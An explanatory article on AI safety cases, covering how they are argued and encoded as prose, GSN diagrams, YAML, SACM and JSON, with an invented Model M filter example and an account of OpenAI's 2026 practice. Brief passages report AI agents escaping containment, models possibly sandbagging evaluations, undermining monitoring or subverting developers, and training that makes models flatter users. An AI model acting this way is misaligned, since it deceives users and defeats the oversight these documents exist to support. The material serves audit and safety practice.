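# Human-readable and machine-readable safety arguments for AI systems, and how auditors use them

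## What a safety argument is and the forms it can be written in

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the conclusion that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases to show regulators why an operation should go ahead. Since 2024, researchers and some AI developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. The same argument can be written as prose, a diagram, structured data or formulas in a logic, and the form determines how much of it a computer can check.

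Published definitions of a safety case include both argument and evidence but differ on which comes first. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines a safety case as a "documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the argument first and has the evidence support it. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses the term for all the documentation that a site operator develops. The order matters because a developer can have a thousand pages of test reports and still have no safety case, if nothing in the reports explains why the results are enough. Buhl and colleagues don't count a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice as a safety case, and they start from the presumption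 that the system is unsafe.

A safety argument consists of claims. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from Bishop and Bloomfield's London consultancy Adelard, defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. For example, "the filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests" is a claim, but "penetration testing" is not, because it only names an activity. Higher claims rest on lower ones, and the lowest rest on evidence, which can be a test result, a log, a proof or a record.

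An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The word "intentionally" is important because readers can't challenge an assumption that the author never noticed and so never wrote down. Older documents can be misleading on this point, since Bishop and Bloomfield classed assumptions and even lower-level claims as "evidence".

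A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The research institute fortiss made a machine-readable version of the SCSC notation in which a defeater can challenge any element of an argument, including assumptions.

### From nuclear sites to frontier AI

The safety case is usually dated to 1965, but the date is not settled. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced it that year, and *Regulatory reform*, a page by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), which shares an author with the first paper, puts the roots of the practice in the nuclear industry of the 1950s. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the conditions on site licences under the 1965 Act,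 not the Act itself, now require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had long meant complying with rules about how to design a product. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking through the safety of its own system. Safety cases made the company responsible for arguing that its system was safe.

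People were writing safety arguments before there was a theory of how to write them. In the early 1990s a project at the University of York produced Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to draw these arguments as diagrams, and Adelard developed a simpler scheme called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both groups built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s work on informal reasoning. GSN became widely used. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

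One of the worst failures of the method also came from military aviation. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had already completed a safety case that concluded the aircraft was safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) reports his inquiry's findings that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or without proper mitigation, and that nobody who flew or serviced the aircraft had helped write the case. He still calls safety cases invaluable. It is less clear whether they make systems safer on average. Habli and colleagues judge the evidence poor because it consists mostly of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of single projects, and they add that most safety methods have the same gap.

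Work on safety cases for frontier AI grew quickly in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues published their outline and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme. Feakins and colleagues object that much of this work uses the name without the substance. In established industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly argue, at release, that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. The criticism seems fair for most of what the field has published, although an outside auditor who arrives after training may have little other evidence to work with.

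### An invented example: Model M 1.0

Model M 1.0, its developer, its tests and every figure about it are invented. The developer offers M through an API, which customers' programs use to send requests to the model. A filter screens each request before it reaches M. The safety case has one top claim, three claims below it and one assumption.

| Label | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C0, top claim | M gives untrained people no material help with serious cyberattacks | C1, C2 and C3 |
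| C1 | The filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests | E1: a log of 1,000 test attempts, of which 4 got through |
| C2 | The developer closes any discovered gap within 7 days | E2: the record of a drill |
| C3 | The tested system is the deployed one | E3: an identity hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes |
| A1, assumption | The testers were as skilled as real attackers | None |

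Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative arguments, and this case has something close to each. C3 is deterministic, because two hashes either match or differ. C1 is probabilistic, because a sample of attempts represents all the requests M will receive. C2 is qualitative and the loosest of the three, because one drill shows only that the team made a repair in time once, and the reader has to judge whether it would do so again under worse conditions, such as over a difficult weekend.

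C0 is vaguer than it should be, because it doesn't define how much help is "material" or which attacks are "serious". Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case whose objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. That figure may be impossible to support with present methods, but a reader can tell what would count as missing it. The example case also expires if the model's capabilities improve by more than a stated amount after release, and the developer must then write a new one.

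One defeater for M's case is that someone can send many harmful requests. If each request has a 0.4% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, someone who sends 200 has about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. This defeater challenges the inference from C1 to C0, so C0 could be false even if C1 is true. C2 partly answers it, provided the developer notices the successful attempt.

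### What 4 failures in 1,000 attempts support

In the test the filter missed 4 attempts of 1,000, a failure rate of 0.4%. The true rate over all harmful requests could be higher, since a lucky sample is always possible. The standard way to allow for luck is a one-sided 95% upper bound. It is the failure rate p at which a test of this size would produce four failures or fewer only 5% of the time:

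Σ (k = 0 to 4) of (1000 choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.0091, or about 0.91%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a result this good would occur in fewer than one test in twenty. The corresponding block rate is about 99.09%, so the test supports C1 at this level of confidence, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A fifth failure would have raised the bound to about 1.05%, and the test would no longer have supported C1 at the same confidence, even though the developer could have truthfully reported that the filter blocked 99.5% of attempts.

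The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble the harmful requests that M will meet in use. Suppose the testers wrote 50 attacks and reworded each of them 20 times. The log would still contain 1,000 lines, but they might provide little more information than 50 independent attempts, which even with no failures give an upper bound of 5.8%. A1 concerns the second condition, resemblance to real requests. If real attackers are better than the testers were, 0.91% is still a correct bound on how often attacks like the testers' succeed, but real attacks may succeed more often, and further calculations from the same log won't reveal the difference.

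### One claim in four forms

Prose is the least formal way to write C1 down:

> If the testers were as skilled as real attackers, the 1,000 test attempts show that the filter in front of M 1.0 blocks at least 99% of harmful requests.

Any literate person can read this. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Annexe 5* that arguments about AI systems are easier for people who are not technical specialists to understand when they are written in natural language. The Office for Nuclear Regulation prescribes no format, but asks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Readers can easily lose that trail over several hundred pages. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases for their length, repetition and obscure language, among other things. Even in the single sentence above, the word "show" stands for the entire statistical step, and nothing in the file marks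 which words are the claim and which are the assumption.

A diagram separates them. In GSN the sentence becomes three shapes and two arrows:

```
┌──────────────────────────────────┐        ╭───────────────────────────╮
│ C1                               │        │ A1                        │
│ The filter blocks at least 99%   │ ─────▷ │ The testers were as       │
│ of harmful requests to M 1.0     │        │ skilled as real attackers │ A
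└──────────────────────────────────┘        ╰───────────────────────────╯
                 │
                 ▼
   ( E1  Log of 1,000 test attempts )
```

A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A circle (here, round brackets) holds a reference to evidence, which GSN calls a solution, and an oval with the letter A holds an assumption. Other shapes hold context, such as the definition of "harmful", justifications, and the strategy by which lower claims support a higher one. A solid arrowhead means "supported by", and a hollow one means "in the context of". No claim may support itself, even indirectly through other claims. An assumption attached to a claim also applies to everything below that claim.

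Under SCSC's rules, the solid arrow in the drawing means that the author asserts the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. The standard states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, but the arrow gives readers who disagree a specific place to point to. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) describes such diagrams as a visual index into the reasoning and the evidence. That is about right, since the log itself is stored elsewhere and someone still has to open it.

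CAE has fewer parts than GSN. A claim may contain its own definitions and scope, and an optional "argument" element explains how the evidence supports the claim, according to NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments*. Feakins and colleagues fault a published CAE case for a frontier model because it links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument element between them. The notation may allow this, but the objection holds because a reader can hardly work out unaided how the evidence supports a claim of no risk at all. CAE is still used for AI, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) bases its reusable templates on it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that GSN is more common.

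Diagrams can also mislead people. Haddon-Cave, who saw GSN charts yards long, repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, one of GSN's main developers at York, about the "illusion of pictures", in which colour and complexity make both authors and readers overconfident. He adds that authors may be tempted to work backwards when a chart's top box already contains the conclusion "safe".

Structured data keeps the shapes and arrows of the diagram and turns them into named fields. The version below follows the format in *Syntax in YAML*, a guide to writing GSN arguments as plain text files:

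```yaml
C1:
  text: The filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests to M 1.0
  nodeType: Goal
  supportedBy: [E1]
  inContextOf: [A1]
E1:
  text: Log of 1,000 test attempts
  nodeType: Solution
A1:
  text: The testers were as skilled as real attackers
  nodeType: Assumption
```

This version is machine-readable because software can identify its parts and links, although the sentences inside are still plain English. The first `nodeType` line is needed because a label that begins with C marks a context by default in this format. Without that line, a program would treat the claim as background information. Larger data standards include SACM for safety cases and OSCAL for security controls. SCSC's *GSN and SACM* translates a GSN assumption into a SACM claim labeled "assumed".

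A program can use such a file to list every claim that lacks evidence or to find everything that depends on A1. It can also confirm that E1 exists in the file, but it cannot tell whether E1 supports C1. If someone changed "99%" to "99.99%", the file would still pass the same checks, although the log would fall far short of supporting the claim.

Software can check the reasoning itself only if the author writes a formal version, with the claims as formulas. Let t be the test, f(t) the number of failures, n(t) the number of attempts, U the 95% upper bound calculated above, and b the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks.

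```
Premise 1    f(t) = 4  and  n(t) = 1000
Premise 2    Skilled(t)
Rule         If Skilled(t) and U(f(t), n(t)) ≤ 0.01, then b ≥ 0.99
Conclusion   b ≥ 0.99
```

A proof tool can compute that U(4, 1000) is about 0.0091, confirm that this is below 0.01, and derive the conclusion. If we change 99% to 99.99% in the conclusion, the derivation fails and the tool reports this. This is an improvement over the YAML file. Habli and colleagues note that researchers at York were already discussing the formalisation of safety arguments in 1995.

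The rule that turns a 95% bound into a flat statement that b is at least 0.99 records the author's decision that 95% confidence is good enough. No theorem of statistics justifies that step, and the tool takes the rule as given. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* traces all the common notations back to Toulmin's inductive reasoning, in which evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. A formal version still relies on an inductive step, but states it as a premise that a reader can find.

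Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with the complexity of large neural networks. They are probably right about proofs of a network's internal workings, but the derivation above needs no such proof because it represents M's filter only by the number b. Its weak point is Premise 2. If the testers were undergraduates with a week of practice, Premise 2 would be false and C1 could well be false too, but the file would be the same and the tool would still report a valid proof.

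## Why organisations write both a human-readable and a machine-readable version

The safety case for Model M has five statements and three pieces of evidence, few enough for one person to keep in mind at once. Real safety cases are far larger, and people with very different jobs have to use them. Organisations write a human-readable version so that people can judge the argument and take responsibility for it, and a machine-readable version so that software can trace, search and help update it. However, the machine-readable version costs money and can become inconsistent with the human-readable one.

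### Who uses a safety case

| Reader | Task | What they need | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Approve or refuse a release | The top claim, the main doubts about it and the remaining risk | Human-readable |
| Engineer | Change the system without undermining the argument | A list of the claims that depend on the part being changed | Machine-readable, with prose for the reasons |
| Auditor | Test whether the argument holds | The whole argument, and a path from each claim to its evidence | Both |
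| Regulator | Decide whether the developer has met its duties | A document that someone at the company answers for | Human-readable |
| Public | Decide how far to trust the developer | A plain account that shows where the company removed something | Human-readable |
| Automated release check | Block a release if a stated condition fails | Exact values, such as an identity hash or an expiry date | Machine-readable |

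An executive who approves a release takes responsibility for the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues describe how, in established industries, a named "risk owner" either accepts that risk or commits more resources to reducing it. M's executive would have to judge whether the testers were skilled enough, which a proof tool treats as an assumption. To judge this, she needs a paragraph on their experience and perhaps a conversation with one of them.

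An engineer who replaces M's filter needs to find the claims that relied on the old one. C1 relied on it directly, and C0 relied on it through C1. Anyone can see this in M's argument, but not in one with several hundred claims. The release check is a program that runs just before deployment, compares the identity hash in E3 with the hash of the file about to go live, and stops the release if they differ. If the only copy of the E3 hash is in a footnote in a long document, the program can't reliably find it.

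Auditors need both versions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not elicit subversion;
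- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Anyone can understand these sentences, but the third covers everything the models have done inside the company, which nobody can check by reading. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will get saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as well as technical documentation.

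Chen, Deng and Du (2023) note in *Trusta* that most concrete safety cases, also called assurance cases, are unpublished for reasons such as security and confidentiality. A structured file might help a little, because an author could mark individual claims as confidential and produce a public copy that shows where claims were removed.

There is also an argument for giving all these readers one safety case instead of separate documents. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of views for and against, cites Lucas Texeira and colleagues for the idea that safety cases can be "boundary objects", which people from different fields (here, basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers) can each use while working on the same problem. This works only if the engineers' file and the policymakers' document contain the same argument.

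### Size and the speed of change

Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that a typical safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. If an assessor reads a page every three minutes and checks each document in an hour, the safety case takes 25 hours and the documents take another 400, or ten 40-hour weeks. These speeds are guesses, but at any plausible speeds, checking the documents takes most of the time.

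OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An assessor who began a ten-week review of GPT-6 Astra's documents on release day would still have been reading when GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

Software can shorten much of the clerical work, but not the part that needs judgement. If an auditor finds an error in one of the 400 documents, a program can follow the links in the machine-readable version upward from that document and list every claim that depends on it. Someone working from prose alone would have to search for the document's title, and could miss claims that cite it differently. The same links let an engineer find all the assumptions about the filter, or all the evidence from before a certain date.

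Inconsistencies in a long safety argument are hard to spot by reading, because two conflicting statements may be 300 pages apart. One chapter might require the filter to block 99% of harmful requests while another relies on it blocking 99.9%, or half the test reports might cover model M 1.0 and the other half a later build. A program can find these conflicts if the machine-readable version stores percentages and version numbers in their own fields.

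Chen and colleagues built Trusta, a tool that uses a language model to propose sub-claims and to turn English sentences into formulas, which other software then checks. Users still have to review and correct the formulas. Chen and colleagues report that Trusta found subtle problems in industrial case studies that manual inspection typically misses. This is encouraging, but they were evaluating their own tool. They also found a similarity of 50% to 80% between safety cases generated by language models and those written by people. Similarity is a weak measure here, because a generated case could closely resemble the human one and still leave out the most serious hazard.

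### What the second version costs, and when one is enough

Someone has to convert the argument into structured data, and then keep the data in step with the prose each time the system changes. Let S be the hours needed for the conversion. For each change, let h be the hours it takes to find the affected claims by hand, q the hours it takes with software, and k the extra hours spent on keeping the machine-readable version current. The conversion pays for itself after

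S / (h − q − k) changes, provided that h is greater than q + k.

If M's developer spends 80 hours on the conversion, and h, q and k are 10, 1 and 2, it breaks even after about 11.4 changes, so the twelfth change brings a net saving. A developer that changes its system monthly would get there in a year, but one that expects two changes before retiring the model never would. The figures are invented, but the formula shows that upkeep can matter more than the conversion. If k rises from 2 to 9, each change saves no time, and the developer never recovers the 80 hours.

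The formula leaves out mistakes. A missed dependency could lead a developer to release a model based on a test that no longer applies, and avoiding one such release might be worth more than all the hours saved. But two versions can also disagree, so an executive might approve one threshold in the prose while the release check enforces a different one in the data.

Prose alone is enough when the argument is short, the system rarely changes and no program has to act on the contents. M's current safety case, for example, would fit on two pages. If M's developer adds a release check, it can put the hash in a small separate file and leave everything else as prose. A machine-readable version alone is rarely enough, because somebody has to approve the release and should be able to read the reasons for it. A third option is to write the argument in prose, give each claim and piece of evidence a fixed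 label, and keep a spreadsheet of which items support which. This provides much of the tracing with little work, and is probably the best place to start for a team writing its first safety case.

Language models can now read prose and answer questions about it, so the machine-readable version may no longer be worth having for search. It is still worth having for release checks, because a check has to give the same answer each time and an auditor has to be able to find out why it gave that answer. A language model could also miss one of the 12 claims that depend on a document, and nobody would know without repeating the search.

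### What AI developers do now

OpenAI has published the most about its recent practice. On 28 September 2026, after a summer in which its agents had escaped their containment, it released early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards some of the results. OpenAI says a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It added that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

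The guidelines mostly set out who is responsible for what. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The safety case covers the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. A second team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and performance reviews take this into account.

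All of that calls for a human-readable version, since nobody can write a useful dissent about an argument they can't follow. A machine-readable version would make another of the guidelines easier to meet. OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing all the affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate a safety case. Someone then has to know which runs relied on the component with the hole. With several runs under way, a database could list them in seconds, and an out-of-date list could leave an unsafe run going.

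Bu reports that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines internally. Mowshowitz calls them a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His doubt is reasonable, because a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, and a checklist doesn't make that argument. He also worries about "the enumeration pattern", and wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well.

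Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". It also described a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before external release. It's unclear what format these safety cases take, or whether they meet the standard that OpenAI had called aspirational in September. OpenAI may have only renamed existing documents, but in the same sentence it announced a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, which suggests that more than the name has changed.

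The evidence is less clear for the other two large developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Feakins and colleagues report that both companies' safety frameworks include safety cases, but for Anthropic they cite a policy from 2024. Anthropic also published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 is one of the company's levels of model capability and matching safeguards. The sketches are written in prose and concern a hypothetical model. In the scenario, the developer has tested the model but cannot rule out that it could deliberately underperform on evaluations or undermine monitoring. The sketches were an exercise in working out what a safety case for such a model might need, and no release depended on them.

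OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a machine-readable safety case, though any of them may keep one internally. For now, anyone who wants to see one for an AI system has to look at research prototypes.

### What developers have to write by law

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it meets Californian and European rules. It serves as both OpenAI's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For each model in scope, OpenAI also records its risk assessment results and safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report, which corresponds to a "transparency report" under the Californian act.

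The nearest thing to a safety case in OpenAI's framework is a written justification of why a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI doesn't call it a safety case, and it could be a single unstructured paragraph, but it has to include the foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. For M, these might be that the developer replaces the filter, or that someone publishes a new way around it. By writing down these conditions, the author lists some of the defeaters in advance, and could store each one as a field for a program to monitor. The framework also sets a definite threshold for severe harm, which M's top claim lacks. Severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

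Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. The second exception is understandable, but a company that releases models in quick succession could use it often. OpenAI also reassesses the framework at least once a year, and publishes a list of material changes within 30 days of an update.

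OpenAI's framework mentions no data format in connection with either set of rules. A compliance document would normally mention such a requirement, so prose probably satisfies both. If so, a developer that writes a machine-readable version does it for its own benefit or its auditors', and would have to do calculations like those in M's example.

### Does writing a safety case bias the people who write it?

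In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of defending the conclusion that the model is safe. He expects this to be worse at AI companies, because a company that couldn't make a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway and would want the document to make it look as good as possible. He had already doubted that companies would produce the most demanding kind of safety case. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he suggests that such a case might have to show a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

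He would prefer companies to publish risk reports. A risk report collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. It also identifies where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out, but it doesn't have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts without a conflict of interest would review the report and comment on anything the company removed from the public version.

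Greenblatt himself gives the main counterargument, which is that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and that a company can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. When evidence is lacking, a developer that must argue for safety should stop, but it can go ahead if critics must show danger instead. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he predicts that developers will write bad safety cases and that pointing out how bad they are won't be enough to make anyone act. He would still accept a safety case inside a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

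The disagreement is largely about what companies and governments will do when a safety case fails. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is only weak evidence against the view that a company will always carry on, because nothing public shows that a failed safety case led to either decision, and a company may find it easier to hold back one model among several than to stop for a year.

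Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a badly made safety case. They argue that in established practice, the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he wants from a risk report. This is a fair account of good practice, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's worry about what companies will do under commercial pressure. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines is a better answer because it gives one person the job of arguing the opposite side, though it would be better still if that person worked for another organisation.

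A machine-readable safety argument can make it a little easier to notice when a team has left out doubts about its claims. If the format has a field for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be wrong, a program can count them, and an auditor who finds 200 claims and no defeaters has good reason to be suspicious. But a team that wants to look thorough can fill the field with doubts it has already answered.

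### Paper safety

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases justify a finished model instead of following it through its life. A team that starts its argument at release can no longer change the training data or the design, so it can only test the model and add safeguards. This creates strong pressure towards what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the organisation has already decided.

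They also argue that AI researchers undermine their own reason for recommending safety cases, which is that safety cases have a record in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. If the AI version leaves out the methods those industries rely on, their record is little evidence that it will work. This argument seems right, but it shows only that supporters of the AI version need evidence of their own, not that the AI version fails.

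Feakins and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The risk begins with the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant text. The developer then trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner has to accept whatever is left, including side effects such as the model flattering users more. Unlike a test report from release week, a record of these steps would show which options the developer had at each stage.

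A defender of current AI practice could answer that the work is only a few years old and that much of it includes monitoring after release. OpenAI's September guidelines also partly address the criticism, since they require the argument before a training run continues, when the developer can still change the run. But they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The reviews that OpenAI described in November cover all three stages, but it is unclear whether they use a single argument throughout. Feakins and colleagues would object if each stage had its own, because they think that separate safety cases hide how decisions at one stage affect the next.

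A machine-readable version makes it easier to maintain one argument from a system's design to its retirement, because an engineer can see after each change which claims need another look. It also makes paper safety easier, because a program can put the new version number and today's date on every page of a 500-page document in a few seconds, even if nobody has reconsidered any of the claims.

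## Encoding a safety argument as structured data

The safety case for Model M is easy to turn into data because it already consists of short, labelled statements. Most safety cases begin as paragraphs, so whoever encodes one first has to work out what the claims are and which of them support which. Suppose M's developer had written this instead:

> Experienced testers attacked our highly robust filter 1,000 times. It blocks at least 99% of harmful requests, and we close any gap within a week.

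This sentence contains C1, C2 and a reference to E1, the log of test attempts. The word "experienced" is a vague form of A1, the assumption that the testers were as skilled as real attackers. "Highly robust" can be removed because no one could check it.

### The steps

1. Split the text into single claims. If half of a sentence could be true while the other half is false, the sentence holds two claims. M's filter could block 99% of harmful requests even if the team took a month to close gaps, so C1 and C2 need separate entries. Words like "because" usually mark a link between claims, and adjectives often hide assumptions.
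2. Give each claim a permanent identifier. It shouldn't include a page or section number, because those change. C1 stays C1 if someone corrects a typo. If someone raises the threshold to 99.5%, the new claim needs a new identifier, so that an auditor's old comment on C1 still refers to the sentence the auditor read.
3. Give each link a type. The minimum is "supports", "is evidence for", "holds only if" and "counts against". From an untyped link between A1 and C1, a program can find that they are related, but not that C1 loses its support if A1 is false.
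4. Attach each piece of evidence with its date and version. For E1, this means the date of the test, the versions of the model and the filter that the testers attacked, and the place where the log is stored. An identity hash makes the version harder to get wrong.
5. Record the assumptions and the open defeaters, including doubts that nobody has answered. When someone does answer one, keep the entry and add the answer, since the next reviewer may have the same doubt.
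6. Name an owner and an expiry condition. The owner is the person who has to respond when someone challenges the claim. An expiry condition works best if a program can test it, such as "the filter's version changes". A condition like "attackers get much better" needs a person to judge it, so it should come with a review date.

Whoever splits the argument into claims should know the system, or at least be able to question the author. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether "experienced" is based on the testers' employment records or on a guess. If there are records, A1 can become an ordinary claim with evidence. It is sensible to stop splitting once every claim has its own evidence or its own owner, because splitting further only adds entries that someone has to maintain.

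### SACM, a vocabulary for arguments

If a team invents its own names for these parts, no other organisation's software will be able to read the file. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, publishes a standard set of names in its *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), which defines what kinds of parts a machine-readable safety case may contain and how they may connect. The formal version is 2.3, from October 2023. OMG released a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026 for information only, so a tool that complies with SACM should still follow 2.3.

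| SACM element | What it records | Example from M's case |
|---|---|---|
| `Claim` | A statement that is either true or false | C1 |
| `ArtifactReference` | A pointer to a log, document or other item | E1 |
| `AssertedEvidence` | The author's assertion that an item helps establish a claim | The link from E1 to C1 |
| `AssertedInference` | The author's assertion that one claim supports another | The link from C1 to C0 |
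| `AssertedContext` | The conditions under which a claim holds | The link from A1 to C1 |
| `ArgumentReasoning` | An explanation of a link | The calculation of the 0.91% upper bound |

The names include the word "asserted" because, as OMG points out, a link is itself an assertion by whoever drew it, much like an arrow in GSN. An author can also make a link count against a claim by setting its `isCounter` field to true, which is how SACM represents counterarguments and counter-evidence.

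SACM defines evidence more narrowly than ordinary usage does. The source of an `AssertedEvidence` link must be an `ArtifactReference`, so software can reject a file in which one claim is linked as evidence for another. Bishop and Bloomfield's older usage, in which a lower-level claim could be "evidence", would fail this check.

Every claim also has a status, which can take six values in OMG's standard:

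- `asserted`, the default, means that the author puts the claim forward and readers should expect support for it;
- `needsSupport` means that the author still owes an argument or evidence;
- `assumed` means that the author deliberately offers no support;
- `axiomatic` means that the author considers the claim true without argument;
- `defeated` means that counter-evidence or a counterargument has overturned it;
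- `asCited` means that the claim takes its status from another claim that it cites.

C2 would be `needsSupport` until the team had held its drill. The author chooses the status, so a file in which every claim is `asserted` shows only that the author stands by all of them. The useful values are probably `assumed` and `needsSupport`, because they let a reviewer list the weak points of a 500-page argument in seconds, if the author marked them honestly.

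A claim has exactly one status in version 2.3. If an auditor finds that M's testers were much less skilled than real attackers, the author should change A1 from `assumed` to `defeated`, but then the file no longer shows that A1 was ever an assumption. OMG's mark-up of changes for version 2.4 includes a separate `isDefeated` field, which would preserve both facts.

SACM also lets authors keep parts of a safety case confidential. An author can group claims into a package and give it one or more interfaces, each listing the claims that a particular audience may see. M's developer could show a regulator everything and show customers only C0, C1 and C2.

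All this makes SACM large. OMG says software can conform to any of five parts of it, so a buyer who hears that a tool "supports SACM" should ask which part. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026) includes simplifying the model among its goals, which suggests that its maintainers find it too complicated.

### Claim C1 in JSON

OMG publishes the SACM metamodel in XML, which is tedious to write by hand. The file below is in JSON, which is simpler and can be read by most programming languages. It borrows SACM's status values and kinds of link, but it isn't a valid SACM file. D1 is a defeater, in this case the concern that the testers may have reworded the same few attacks many times.

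```json
{ "claims": [
    { "id": "C1", "status": "asserted", "owner": "Head of safeguards",
      "text": "The filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests to M 1.0",
      "metric": "block_rate", "operator": ">=", "threshold": 0.99,
      "expires": { "on": "2027-06-30", "ifChanged": ["model", "filter"] } },
    { "id": "A1", "status": "assumed", "text": "The testers were as skilled as real attackers" },
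    { "id": "D1", "status": "needsSupport", "text": "Many attempts reworded the same few attacks" } ],
  "evidence": [
    { "id": "E1", "file": "attempts.csv", "date": "2026-11-02",
      "model": "M 1.0", "filter": "3.2", "attempts": 1000, "failures": 4 } ],
  "links": [
    { "id": "L1", "type": "evidence", "from": "E1", "to": "C1",
      "reasoning": "The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.91%" },
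    { "id": "L2", "type": "context", "from": "A1", "to": "C1" },
    { "id": "L3", "type": "inference", "counter": true, "from": "D1", "to": "L1" } ] }
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `id` | The permanent identifier of a claim, a piece of evidence or a link |
| `status` | The author's view of the claim, in SACM's terms |
| `owner` | The person who answers for C1 and for anything attached to it |
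| `text` | The claim in plain English |
| `metric`, `operator`, `threshold` | The same claim as a comparison that a program can make |
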